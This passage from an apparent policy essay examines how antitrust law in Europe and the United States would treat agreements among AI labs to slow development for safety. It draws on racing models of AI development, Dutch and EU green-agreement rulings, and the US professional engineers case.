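
Gan states explicitly that the common rule is the joint-profit optimum, the pace that maximizes the labs' combined payoff. The rule therefore shares a cartel's objective, even though it resembles an ideal safety pact in cutting the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. A monopolist would choose the same 69 months, because if the three labs merge, N equals 1 and the racing hurdle, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, reduces to r, the hurdle under the common rule.

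That payoff leaves out almost everything in the outsider version of the welfare test. It excludes the public's losses from a catastrophe and all consumer surplus, even from the services that labs sell during the takeoff period. Customers who want better AI soon would prefer a faster pace than the labs do, while people who mainly fear a catastrophe would prefer a slower one. The restraint that labs choose may therefore be too strong or too weak.

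A small extension of Gan's model shows what decides between the two. Measure everything relative to the labs' combined stake, and let g be what outsiders will gain from the finished technology. Let K be everything else that outsiders would lose in a catastrophe, such as their lives and existing wealth. Finally, let w be the monthly cost of waiting that discounting misses, including the better models customers would have had in the meantime. One more month of delay then benefits labs and outsiders together if

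V × (1 + g + K) ≥ r × (1 + g) + w.

If K and w are both zero, the condition becomes V ≥ r, the same threshold as under the common rule, however large g is. Even if outsiders gain 44 times as much as the labs, as Nordhaus's average would suggest, leaving out that gain does not by itself change the condition, because a delay postpones it along with the labs' profits and a catastrophe destroys both.

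The remaining terms, rK and w, have opposite effects. The labs move too fast if rK is larger than w, and too slowly if it is smaller. With g at 44, a K of 100 would lower the right hurdle from 0.25 to about 0.08 percent a month and justify a longer delay than the labs would choose. If K were zero and outsiders lost the equivalent of 22.5 percent of the labs' stake for each month of waiting, the right hurdle would be 0.75 percent a month, and the takeoff period should last 55 months instead of 69.

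K could be very large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head, but the labs' payoff includes none of that value.

But w could be large too, at least for some people. At the end of the 69 months, one more month of waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe by about a quarter of a percentage point. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone, while the finished technology would cure a patient whose illness carries a 1 percent risk of death each month. The extra month would raise her overall risk of death but lower a healthy young person's. The earlier months are easier to justify. A common rule that could delay arrival by no more than 12 months would still lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

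### Ending the contest for the prize

In Gan's model, business stealing harms society because labs go dangerously fast to win the prize from each other. The stealing is not a social loss in itself. Halving κ, which makes the contest half as decisive, lengthens the takeoff period to 29 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent. Shrinking the prize by cutting π from 0.5 to 0.25 also lowers the probability to about 49 percent.

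Competitors can weaken a contest by sharing the prize. Tan proposes doing this with a windfall clause, a commitment to share the gains from winning the race. He finds that a large enough share would remove the incentive to deploy at an expected loss. Cartels also share prizes. When the South African cement producers assigned each other fixed market shares, no producer had much reason to undercut the rest. If AI labs pooled their profits, they would have less reason to rush to release a dangerous model, but also less reason to lower prices or fix a poor product.

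It therefore matters who receives the shared prize. A lab that must pay much of a windfall into a public fund has less to gain from coming first, but it does not profit when a rival raises prices, as it would if the labs paid the money to each other. Tan also considers making labs liable for the harm they cause, which makes unsafe deployment more expensive and leaves them competing for customers.

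Some ways of weakening the contest would even increase ordinary competition. Gan notes that an early lead is less decisive if customers can switch to a later model. Rules that make switching easy could therefore lower κ and would also push labs to keep prices down. Long contracts that tie customers to a lab make an early lead more valuable and give every lab more reason to race.

A limit on research can likewise leave the market for existing models unrestricted. Under Gan's common rule, labs put almost 95 percent of their computing power into serving customers, up from 45 percent when they race. If the labs kept competing on price, customers might get more or cheaper service from current models while waiting for better ones. Gan's model does not include prices or demand, so he does not claim customers would gain overall. He argues for treating agreements on research pace and safety differently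 from agreements on prices or output, though he does not claim an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

A safety standard avoided the problem in the market with 30 of harm per unit because the device removed all of the harm. In Gan's model, requiring labs to spend more on safety removes only part of the harm, and labs respond by racing faster. If every lab puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety and racing labs put the rest into capability research, the probability of catastrophe is still 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability is 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

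One careful lab also achieves little alone. If one of the three slows down to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This supports a binding agreement over separate pledges.

### More labs and open findings

Adding a lab raises the racing hurdle in two ways. Each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard, and each has one more rival to win the prize from. With Gan's figures, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

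These numbers apply when a new lab brings its own computing power but leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged at any given pace. If every lab adds its own hazard, each may slow down as others enter, but the overall danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms. These smaller firms shift resources from safety to speed, and when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them.

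The idea is more than a decade old. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, imagined n teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose

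s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0, if a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity between the two teams eliminates the risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams increased the danger in most cases, though they could reduce it when each team knew only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested merging teams into joint projects or having them agree on common aims. Their model has no customers, so mergers harm no one in it. In a real market, a merger could raise prices and slow improvement. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

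Gan found a way to reach the common rule's pace without a merger or an agreement to slow down. If every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest ends. A lab that does more research then brings forward everyone's arrival by 1/N as much as if all N labs had done the same, and it increases the shared hazard in the same proportion. Its own comparison becomes V/N ≥ r/N, which simplifies to the common rule's V ≥ r.

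One AI Futures Project proposal relies on a similar incentive. It would require a company to spend part of its computing power on research whose results and code it publishes, with limited exceptions. The company would have little reason to use that part to make its models more capable, since it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Gan's model leaves out the separate cost of contributing to the shared frontier. If labs counted that cost, they might do even less research than the common rule calls for. With or without a pact, the common rule's pace is still only the one that suits the labs.

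In practice, publication would also fall short of Gan's ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps its head start until then, and one that keeps some research private can still get ahead. Foreign rivals could use the published findings too, an effect the model leaves out.

Sharing information about progress is different from sharing the progress itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk for the two teams rises from 50 to 67 percent if both know exactly how capable each of them is, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes more chances. These teams cannot use each other's work, whereas Gan's labs share their work so that nobody is ahead. An agreement to exchange test scores could therefore speed up a race that an agreement to publish findings would slow down. But teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once, so neither can respond when it sees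 the other slow down.

### When restraint needs no agreement

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond the level that safety knowledge has reached. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, so β measures business stealing. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

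The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how dangerous a race from the safety threshold would be for the firms.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain | Need for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Racing, but not lasting restraint | Both prefer racing, so they would not agree to pace |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | Either racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but each must expect the other to pace |
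| **Above (1 − g)α** | Pacing, but not racing from every position | Each has its own reason to slow down |

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms could settle into either racing or pacing. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows down gets 0.3448 from racing, relative to its initial profits, and 0.3396 from pausing until the rival catches up. It therefore keeps racing, although both firms would do better by pacing together. An agreement is most useful here, and it may need little enforcement, since each firm wants to pace if it expects the other to.

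The middle region is (1 − g)β wide. Without business stealing, it would disappear, and the firms would choose the outcome they both preferred without an agreement. Faster safety research also shrinks the region and lowers both cutoffs. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms pace themselves at some levels of danger that would previously have led to a race. Funding safety research could therefore achieve part of what a pact would, without limiting competition.

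The third region is less reassuring if the firms start late. Even at a high hazard, a leader already far beyond the safety threshold may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. Secrecy is another difficulty, since a firm may see its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys a model. In the middle region, if the danger also has a low enough ceiling, the firms can sustain pacing only when the lag is short, because a longer lag lets a firm build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At high hazard, pacing remains possible whatever the lag, but so does racing, at least under the weaker definition of equilibrium used for this case. An outside evaluator inside each lab could shorten the lag, and the agreement would then need to cover inspection more than speed.

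How far firms race also depends on how much they trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) presents an earlier model in which firms can permanently stop development. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and both know that they are rational, they still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, though in several versions of the model not much further. If each strongly suspects that the other will never be willing to stop, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

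Cooperation between the firms does not always increase safety. In the September model, Fudenberg and Koh describe conditions in the middle region under which both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing along the safety threshold. Unlike pacing, taking turns carries a risk of disaster, so the more profitable form of cooperation is also the more dangerous one. The public might mistake this arrangement for a safety pact if it saw only two rivals holding back for each other.

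The hazard in these models threatens only the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms do not count losses to anyone else, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they did. A danger below the lower cutoff, where two profit-seeking firms would both rather race, can therefore still be intolerable to the people exposed to it.

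## Whose gains and losses count: European rulings on green agreements

The result of a welfare test depends on whose gains and losses it includes. The American economist Oliver Williamson gave this problem its standard form in his 1968 article *Economies as an Antitrust Defense*. He considered a merger that lets the merged firm charge more but also lowers its costs, and worked out how large the saving must be to justify the higher price.

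The market from the worked example, without the harm, can illustrate his answer. Competitors sell 100 units at cost. Suppose a merger cuts the cost of each unit by 5, and the merged firm raises the price by 10. Buyers now take 90 units. They pay 900 more for those units and lose another 50 of value on the 10 units they no longer buy. The firm gains the 900, plus 450 from its lower costs. Total welfare rises by 400, although buyers are 950 worse off.

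A small saving can outweigh a fairly large price rise because it applies to every unit still sold, while the deadweight loss comes only from the few units no longer sold. In this example, a saving of about 0.56 a unit would be enough. Williamson treated the 900 as a transfer and left it out of the comparison, though he accepted that its effect on the distribution of income might matter.

A consumer-welfare standard puts the 900 back in. Under this standard the firms' profits do not count and buyers must not lose, so the merger fails. The standard resembles the outsider version of the welfare test, but it protects a smaller group. The saving from a merger goes to the firm, whereas the benefit of a safety pact goes to whoever would have suffered the harm, and many of those people may never buy the product. If s is the share of the avoided harm that would have fallen on buyers, a pact passes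 a buyers-only standard when

B + sH ≥ 0.

The safety standard in the worked example costs buyers 950 and prevents 3,000 of harm. Under a test that counts only buyers' gains and losses, it passes if at least 32 percent of that harm would have fallen on buyers. Although it is the best pact in the example, it would fail if their share were smaller, as it could be if the smoke drifted mostly over other people.

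### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet four conditions. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) gave an early account of how these rules would apply to AI companies that cooperate on safety. The companies would have to prove that their agreement met all four conditions.

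| Condition | What the companies must show | Relation to the welfare test |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit** | The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | There must be a real gain, such as less harm or lower costs; rent does not qualify |
| **Fair share for consumers** | Consumers get enough of the benefit to make up for what they lose | Close to the outsider version, but limited to consumers |
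| **Indispensability** | No practicable, less restrictive arrangement would bring the same benefit | Compares the pact with a milder one, not only with having no pact |
| **Competition not eliminated** | Rivalry survives in a substantial part of the market | Protects buyers and entrants from later losses, however large the present benefit |

An authority that followed Williamson would only need to add up costs and benefits, but the fair-share condition also requires it to check whether consumers get a fair share of the benefits. The limit of 70 units in the worked example passes the total-welfare version of the test, but it would fail the fair-share condition even if buyers had suffered all the harm.

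The limit would also fail the indispensability condition, because the safety standard removes more harm at less cost to buyers. An agreement that eliminates competition fails the condition on remaining competition, however much harm it avoids.

Authorities have applied the conditions with actual figures in three cases. The European Commission decided the case on washing machines, and the Dutch competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), assessed the agreements on coal and chicken.

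| | Washing machines, 1999 | Coal plants, 2013 | Chicken, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restriction** | Makers stop producing and importing inefficient models | Power companies close five plants early | Supermarkets stop selling regular chicken |
| **Cost counted** | €6.30 to €60 per upgraded machine | €75 million a year in higher electricity prices | €1.46 per kilo of breast fillet |
| **Benefit counted** | Lower electricity bills and less pollution | €30 million a year from cleaner air | €0.82 per kilo, mostly for animal welfare |
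| **Whose benefit** | Buyers and society as a whole | People in the Netherlands | Buyers of chicken |
| **Result** | Exempted until the end of 2001 | Conditions not met | Conditions not met |

### Washing machines

CECED, the European association of appliance makers, notified the agreement on behalf of manufacturers with about 90 percent of the market, and later signatories raised this to 95 percent. The manufacturers promised to stop offering nearly all machines in energy classes D to G, where A is the most efficient. According to the Spanish text of the ruling, the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), these classes covered almost 63 percent of models in 1995 but only 10 to 11 percent of the machines sold in 1997. Under the agreement, manufacturers that already concentrated on efficient machines could count on their rivals to stop offering the less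 efficient ones, which tended to be cheaper, in a market that had stopped growing. The Commission therefore treated the agreement as a restriction of competition that needed an exemption.

Upgrading a machine raised its production cost by 1.2 to 11.5 percent of the average sale price. A household would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often it washed and what it paid for power. Since machines lasted 12 years on average, most buyers would gain even without counting the reduction in pollution.

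The Commission argued that energy labels alone would not deliver all the environmental benefit, because buyers ignore costs that fall on others. This explains why the market produced too much pollution, but not why households passed up their own savings until manufacturers made an agreement, when a label on each machine already showed its energy class.

CECED estimated that by 2010 the agreement would cut emissions by 3.5 million tons of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tons of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tons of nitrous oxide. At the prices per ton that the Commission used, these cuts were worth roughly €230 million to €360 million. The Commission concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the increase in purchase costs. It added that these benefits would give users a fair share even if no individual buyer gained anything.

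That last statement comes close to the outsider version of the welfare test, but the Commission didn't need it, because buyers were gaining anyway. The estimates of energy saved and pollution avoided came from CECED, which was asking for the exemption.

The Commission considered three milder arrangements in assessing whether the agreement was indispensable. An industry-wide average target would have let makers sell some inefficient machines, but large retailers could have concentrated their orders on those. Information campaigns would have achieved less. The European ecolabel did nothing to remove the worst machines, since it only rewarded the best.

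The makers still competed on price, brand and technical features, and each could meet the standard in its own way. They reported their sales to an independent notary, who released only the totals. South Africa's cement producers had used an audit firm in much the same way to police their cartel, but the Commission accepted this arrangement as a way to check progress on energy use.

### Coal plants

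In 2013 Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed an Energy Agreement. Under it, power companies planned to close five coal plants built in the 1980s, which made up about 10 percent of the country's generating capacity. Their trade association asked whether the plan complied with competition law, and ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* gave an informal answer.

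ACM expected the closures to raise the wholesale price of electricity by about 0.9 percent between 2016 and 2021, which would cost users €75 million a year. It valued the resulting cuts in air pollution at about €14 million a year for nitrogen oxides, €11 million for sulphur dioxide and €4 million for fine particles. It rounded the total to €30 million, which left users with a net loss of €45 million a year.

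The closures would also have cut the plants' carbon dioxide emissions by 4.7 million tons a year, but ACM gave this almost no weight. The European emissions trading system limits the total that power stations and factories may emit, so other companies could have used the permits that the Dutch plants no longer needed. ACM accepted that those companies would spend less on reducing their own emissions. But the saving would spread across all the countries in the system, and little would reach Dutch electricity users.

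Leaving out the carbon dioxide decided the case, because a value of about €9.60 a ton would have closed the gap. At the €41 to €61 a ton that the Commission had used for washing machines, the carbon dioxide would have been worth between €193 million and €287 million a year. But Europe had no emissions trading system when the Commission made that calculation, so each ton saved then cut total emissions by a ton. If the permits moved emissions elsewhere, ACM was right to leave the carbon out under any version of the welfare test.

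The total-welfare version could still have given a different result. Whatever part of the €75 million became extra profit for power companies would have cancelled out, leaving only the increase in generation costs. Leaving imports aside, the plan would have passed if that increase was below €30 million a year. ACM had no reason to calculate it, because producers' profits do not count towards a fair share for consumers. A member of its board wrote in ACM's *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that the assessment was not an extensive social cost-benefit analysis and gave no opinion on whether the closures were socially desirable.

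The companies also argued that they would commit to offshore wind farms only if the closures went ahead, and wanted ACM to count the wind farms' benefits. ACM refused because those benefits did not follow directly from closing coal plants. If such indirect benefits counted, members of a cartel could justify almost any restriction by promising to do something useful with the proceeds.

ACM did not examine indispensability, because the plan had already failed the test on benefits. But it suggested that the companies look for a less restrictive arrangement, which might have raised prices less.

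### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013, Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed that by 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met a higher standard, called the Chicken of Tomorrow. The birds would grow more slowly and have slightly more room, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. The agreement also covered antibiotics, animal feed and pollution. The participating supermarkets sold about 95 percent of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought.

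*Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014), the study behind ACM's assessment, measured how much buyers valued these changes. The researchers showed people pairs of chicken products that differed in price and in how the birds had lived, and inferred from their choices what each improvement was worth. They also varied whether many or few other people bought the same product, since someone may be willing to pay for animal welfare only if others do too.

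Buyers were willing to pay 68 cents more per kilo of breast fillet for better animal welfare and 14 cents more for the environmental measures. ACM counted no benefit from lower antibiotic use, because the sector was on course to meet its target for reducing antibiotics without the agreement. The benefits came to 82 cents per kilo and the cost to €1.46, so buyers would lose 64 cents on every kilo.

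Peter van Horne, the economist who had estimated the €1.46, objected to how ACM used it. According to Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*, he told a meeting that the figure was the extra cost to supermarkets, which might not pass all of it on to shoppers. He also criticized the calculation for assigning the whole cost to breast fillet, when other products could bear part of it.

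By ACM's figures, buyers would have gained if supermarkets had passed on less than about 56 percent of the cost. The agreement would then have met a buyers-only standard but still failed a total-welfare one, because someone in the supply chain would have had to pay the rest. The cartel in the worked example had the opposite effect, raising total welfare at the expense of outsiders.

A more basic objection is that the chickens bear the harm but buy nothing, so their welfare counted only to the extent that shoppers would pay for it. Bos, van den Belt and Feindt (2018), in *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law*, describe critics who regard this as a category mistake because it treats an ethical judgement as a consumer preference. Bos and colleagues also note that ACM required proof only that consumers perceived an improvement, not that animals would be better off. Measuring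 animal welfare directly might not have saved the agreement, since the animal-welfare experts whom Mulder and colleagues consulted expected a slight improvement at most.

People in the survey appeared willing to pay almost €12 a kilo extra for chicken with a one-star welfare label, whose birds had access to a covered outdoor area. This is hard to take at face value, because the extra amount alone was more than the chicken's full price in the shops, yet the chicken had only a small share of the market. ACM inferred that shoppers needed better information. People may also have overstated what they would pay, in which case the 82 cents was probably too high as well.

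ACM doubted that the agreement was indispensable, because supermarkets already competed to sell more humane chicken. A commentary on the case, Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability*, found this unconvincing because shoppers who choose organic chicken care less about price than those who buy the cheapest kind. A niche market for expensive chicken therefore does not show that a supermarket could drop the cheapest kind without losing customers.

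Later events mostly supported ACM. By July 2017 every Dutch supermarket chain had its own brand based on the Chicken of Tomorrow, according to Bos and colleagues. A later ACM study found that virtually all the chicken on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the agreement required. But competition may not have been the only cause. Bos and colleagues point out that the failed agreement had given the chains a shared standard to copy, and that an animal-welfare group had been publicly shaming supermarkets that sold the cheapest chicken.

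### Benefits to people who do not buy

The chicken case did not settle how to treat benefits to people outside the market. In the washing-machine case, the Commission had said that benefits to society could be enough. According to Bos and colleagues, it took a narrower view during the Dutch debate, saying that benefits must reach the actual users of the product and that an authority may not count benefits to society as a whole.

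The narrow view protects buyers from financing other people's benefits without a vote. It also limits what companies can claim, since a benefit spread thinly across millions of people is hard to check. The objection is that the buyers helped cause the harm. A builder who pays 6 for a bag of cement that costs 9 once the harm is counted gets his bargain partly at the neighbours' expense, and it isn't obvious that he deserves compensation when the bargain ends. ACM adopted a version of this argument in its 2020 draft guidelines, which would have allowed some environmental agreements to leave buyers less than fully compensated.

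The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, its general guidance on cooperation between competitors, take a middle position. They accept benefits that buyers get from using a product, such as lower electricity bills, benefits that buyers value for the sake of others, such as animal welfare, and "collective benefits", which reach people whether or not they buy. Collective benefits count only if the buyers belong to the group that benefits, or overlap substantially with it, and their share of the benefit makes up for their losses. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel are among those who benefit, because they also breathe the cleaner air, but Europeans who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton probably are not, because they probably don't live where farmers use less water and fertilizer to grow it.

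*Green antitrust conundrum* (Hashimzade, Hatsor and Jelnov, 2024) describes these guidelines as extending consumer benefit beyond the people directly affected in the market. This is true of the kind of benefit companies may claim, but the amount they may count is still B + sH, where s is the buyers' own share. The paper also summarizes the criticism that competition authorities lack the expertise to value environmental benefits for the general population, and that environmental agencies would do it better.

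Britain's CMA went further in its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, but only for agreements that combat climate change. Under these agreements, companies may count benefits to all consumers in the United Kingdom, including those who never buy the product. For other environmental agreements, such as those on air quality or biodiversity, the benefits must still reach consumers in the affected market. The CMA also said it would not fine companies that discussed an agreement with it in advance and resolved any concerns it raised.

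The difference between the Commission's and the CMA's approaches can decide a case. Suppose the 3,000 of harm in the worked example is climate damage to people in Britain, and buyers suffer a fifth of it. The safety standard costs buyers 950, so it fails under the Commission's approach, which counts only the 600 of harm that buyers avoid, but passes under the CMA's, which counts the full 3,000. Neither approach counts the members' profits as a benefit to consumers, and the CMA's leaves out people in other countries, who suffer most of the damage from climate change.

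### Subscribers and everyone else

AI safety fits awkwardly into both sets of guidance. The CMA's guidance covers only environmental agreements. The Commission defines sustainability more widely, to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so AI companies might try to bring a safety pact under its guidelines. They could also rely on Article 101(3) directly, since its conditions do not depend on the type of benefit. Hua and Belfield assumed this when they wrote that ethical or safety improvements would have to outweigh effects such as higher prices and lower output.

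Most of the people whom a pact would protect from a catastrophe do not pay for an AI subscription. This matters less if the catastrophe is severe enough that subscribers would be among the victims. Suppose a pact costs each subscriber $60 a year through higher prices and later releases. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a person. At that rate, subscribers would break even on a pact that lowered their own risk of death by 6 in a million each year. Such a pact would pass the narrowest standard without counting benefits to anybody else.

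The result is different for smaller harms. Suppose the pact costs 10 million subscribers $60 each, or $600 million in total, and prevents $2 billion of damage from AI-assisted fraud, spread evenly over 100 million people, including the subscribers. Each person gains $20 from the prevented fraud. Subscribers are still $400 million worse off as a group, so the pact fails a buyers-only standard, although everyone else gains $1.8 billion in total. The dispute over whether to count benefits outside the market therefore matters most for harms that are serious but not catastrophic.

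Buyers and the public may also overlap more as AI spreads. European law counts indirect users as consumers, including the customers of businesses that use a product. In the coal case, almost everyone who breathed the air also used electricity, so ACM could compare the two effects without worrying much about whether they fell on the same people within the Netherlands. If most people come to depend on services that run on AI, the same could be true of a pact among AI companies.

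ACM's treatment of carbon dioxide would be a more serious obstacle. If the members of a pact trained fewer models and outside labs rented the computing power this freed, some of the danger would move to those labs. The companies would have to show how much danger the pact still prevented. They would also have to explain what they gained from the pause, since Hua and Belfield note that companies are most likely to meet the benefit condition when they combine different skills or assets. Joint safety research during a delay fits that description better than the delay itself.

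The chicken case suggests how an authority might challenge indispensability. Hua and Belfield observe that AI companies already compete on how responsible they are, much as supermarkets competed on animal welfare, so an authority could argue that customers who want safety can choose a safer lab. But a customer who switches to a careful lab is still exposed to an accident at a careless one, whereas a shopper who buys better chicken gets it whatever other people buy. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a rule binding all three labs would. An authority could reasonably accept this argument for a limit on pace and still reject an agreement on subscription prices.

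Whether the labs met the remaining condition would depend on how much they still competed. The washing-machine makers had 95 percent of their market and met it because they still competed on price and features. Dutch supermarkets sold the same share of the country's chicken, but ACM had doubts because shoppers would have had few places left to buy regular chicken. Labs that paused developing new models but still competed to sell existing ones would have a better case than labs that also limited sales.

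The labs would have to make that case under considerable legal risk. Companies can no longer obtain a formal exemption like the one the washing-machine makers received, and must judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions. Hua and Belfield warn that an informal understanding can count as an agreement even if nobody carries it out, that the law can reach foreign companies with customers in Europe, and that fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The labs would also bear the burden of proof. When the Dutch power companies challenged the assumptions behind ACM's forecasts, ACM replied that the uncertainty could work in either direction and that the companies could not claim the benefit of the doubt.

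## How American courts treat safety as a defence for restricting competition

ACM found that the benefits of cleaner air were too small to justify higher electricity prices. An American court might not have considered those benefits at all.

The main American law against cartels is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Taken literally, this would outlaw most business, because a mill that promises its flour to one baker can no longer sell it to another. Courts have therefore applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

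Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking what harm they did or why the parties made them. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers normally get this treatment. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They study the industry, the history of the restriction and its effects to decide whether the restriction promotes or suppresses competition. They don't accept a justification unrelated to competition, however reasonable it is.

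Many legitimate deals include a restriction that would be suspect on its own. In an English case from 1711, a man who sold his bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The court upheld the promise, since few people would pay much for a bakery whose customers could follow the old baker to a new shop nearby. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint, a limit that serves a legitimate sale or joint project and goes no further than reasonably necessary. A restraint that serves no such sale or project is called naked. In 1898 William Howard Taft, then a judge and later president, relied on this distinction when he rejected the argument that competitors may agree on a price as long as the price is reasonable.

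The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce the act. Private plaintiffs can too, as the subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* are trying to do. Businesses and individuals bring most American antitrust suits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Plaintiffs who win normally collect three times their loss. If a pact illegally cost 10 million subscribers $60 each, its members could owe them $1.8 billion.

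These rules match neither version of the welfare test. A court applying the rule of reason is concerned with the rivalry that protects customers and entrants, and it has no obvious way to count H, the harm that the rest of the public avoids.

### The engineers and their fees

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants who designed bridges, factories and other structures. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade members to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. A client who disliked the fee could only break off talks and start again with another engineer.

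When the government sued in 1972, the Society replied that competitive bidding would endanger the public because it would push fees down and lead engineers to skimp on testing and calculation. The argument had some economic merit. Fees made up about 5 percent of construction costs, so a careless design that added 1 percent to the cost of a building would wipe out a 20 percent saving on the fee.

The trial court made no finding on whether bidding had ever led to unsafe work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it had no need to. The reasoning rests on four premises:

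- Under the rule of reason, a court may consider only how an agreement affects competition.
- The ban could protect safety only by keeping fees up, so the Society's defence confirmed the harm to competition.
- Congress had already decided that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and safety is among the qualities that improve when buyers can choose.
- Judges cannot make an exception for dangerous products, because cars, drugs, food, aircraft parts and countless other things are dangerous if badly made.

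An industry that considers competition too dangerous must therefore ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done. Under the ruling, clients could still ignore price, and individual engineers could still refuse to quote one. Although Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society preferred, the Court said that one buyer's decision not to seek bids doesn't entitle sellers to impose that decision on every other buyer.

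Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the ban was illegal but thought the Court had gone too far. He thought the ban failed whether or not quality counted as a benefit, because it stopped clients from comparing prices even when every engineer had full information about the job. He worried about useful rules that reduce competition, such as a medical association's minimum standards of competence, which may keep some people out of the profession. His approach is close to the European condition of indispensability. It would let a court reject a restriction that goes further than safety requires without deciding that safety never counts.

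### When the harm falls on strangers

Both AI systems and engineering projects can hurt people who never chose the supplier. A client can consider safety when choosing an engineer, but a bridge collapse can also hurt drivers who had no part in that choice. The Court acknowledged that defective products can harm "the public at large" and still rejected the defence. A lab that defended a restriction by citing harm to third parties would therefore be raising a point that the Court had at least partly considered.

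The premise that competition improves safety fails as a prediction in such cases. Cement buyers will not pay extra to spare a plant's neighbours the smoke. Engineering was probably an intermediate case. States licensed engineers, and a collapse could ruin the client as well as harm drivers, so clients had their own reasons to care about safety.

The premise about Congress is stronger because it concerns who should decide. Harm to strangers is, if anything, a reason to prefer a legislature, since strangers can vote for its members but have no say in a trade association. But the Court's own account of the statute weakens the premise. The Court said that section 1 "cannot mean what it says" and that Congress had left judges to give the act its shape. Although Congress chose competition in 1890, the Court decided how few exceptions to allow, and it could have made one for harm that the market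 leaves out.

The objection that judges are badly placed to weigh danger is stronger when the harm is hard to measure. Courts do put a value on deaths, but usually after an accident. To approve a pause in AI development, a judge would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, and the companies asking for approval would hold much of the evidence. A trial would be a poor way to choose between the probabilities Gan tried, 75 and 25 percent.

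The remaining premise is that a safety defence confirms the offence. The engineers' ban worked only by supporting fees, whereas a pause in research need not raise the price of any existing model. But a pause does work by delaying new models, and a court that regarded this delay as reduced output could apply the Supreme Court's words about the engineers to the labs almost unchanged.

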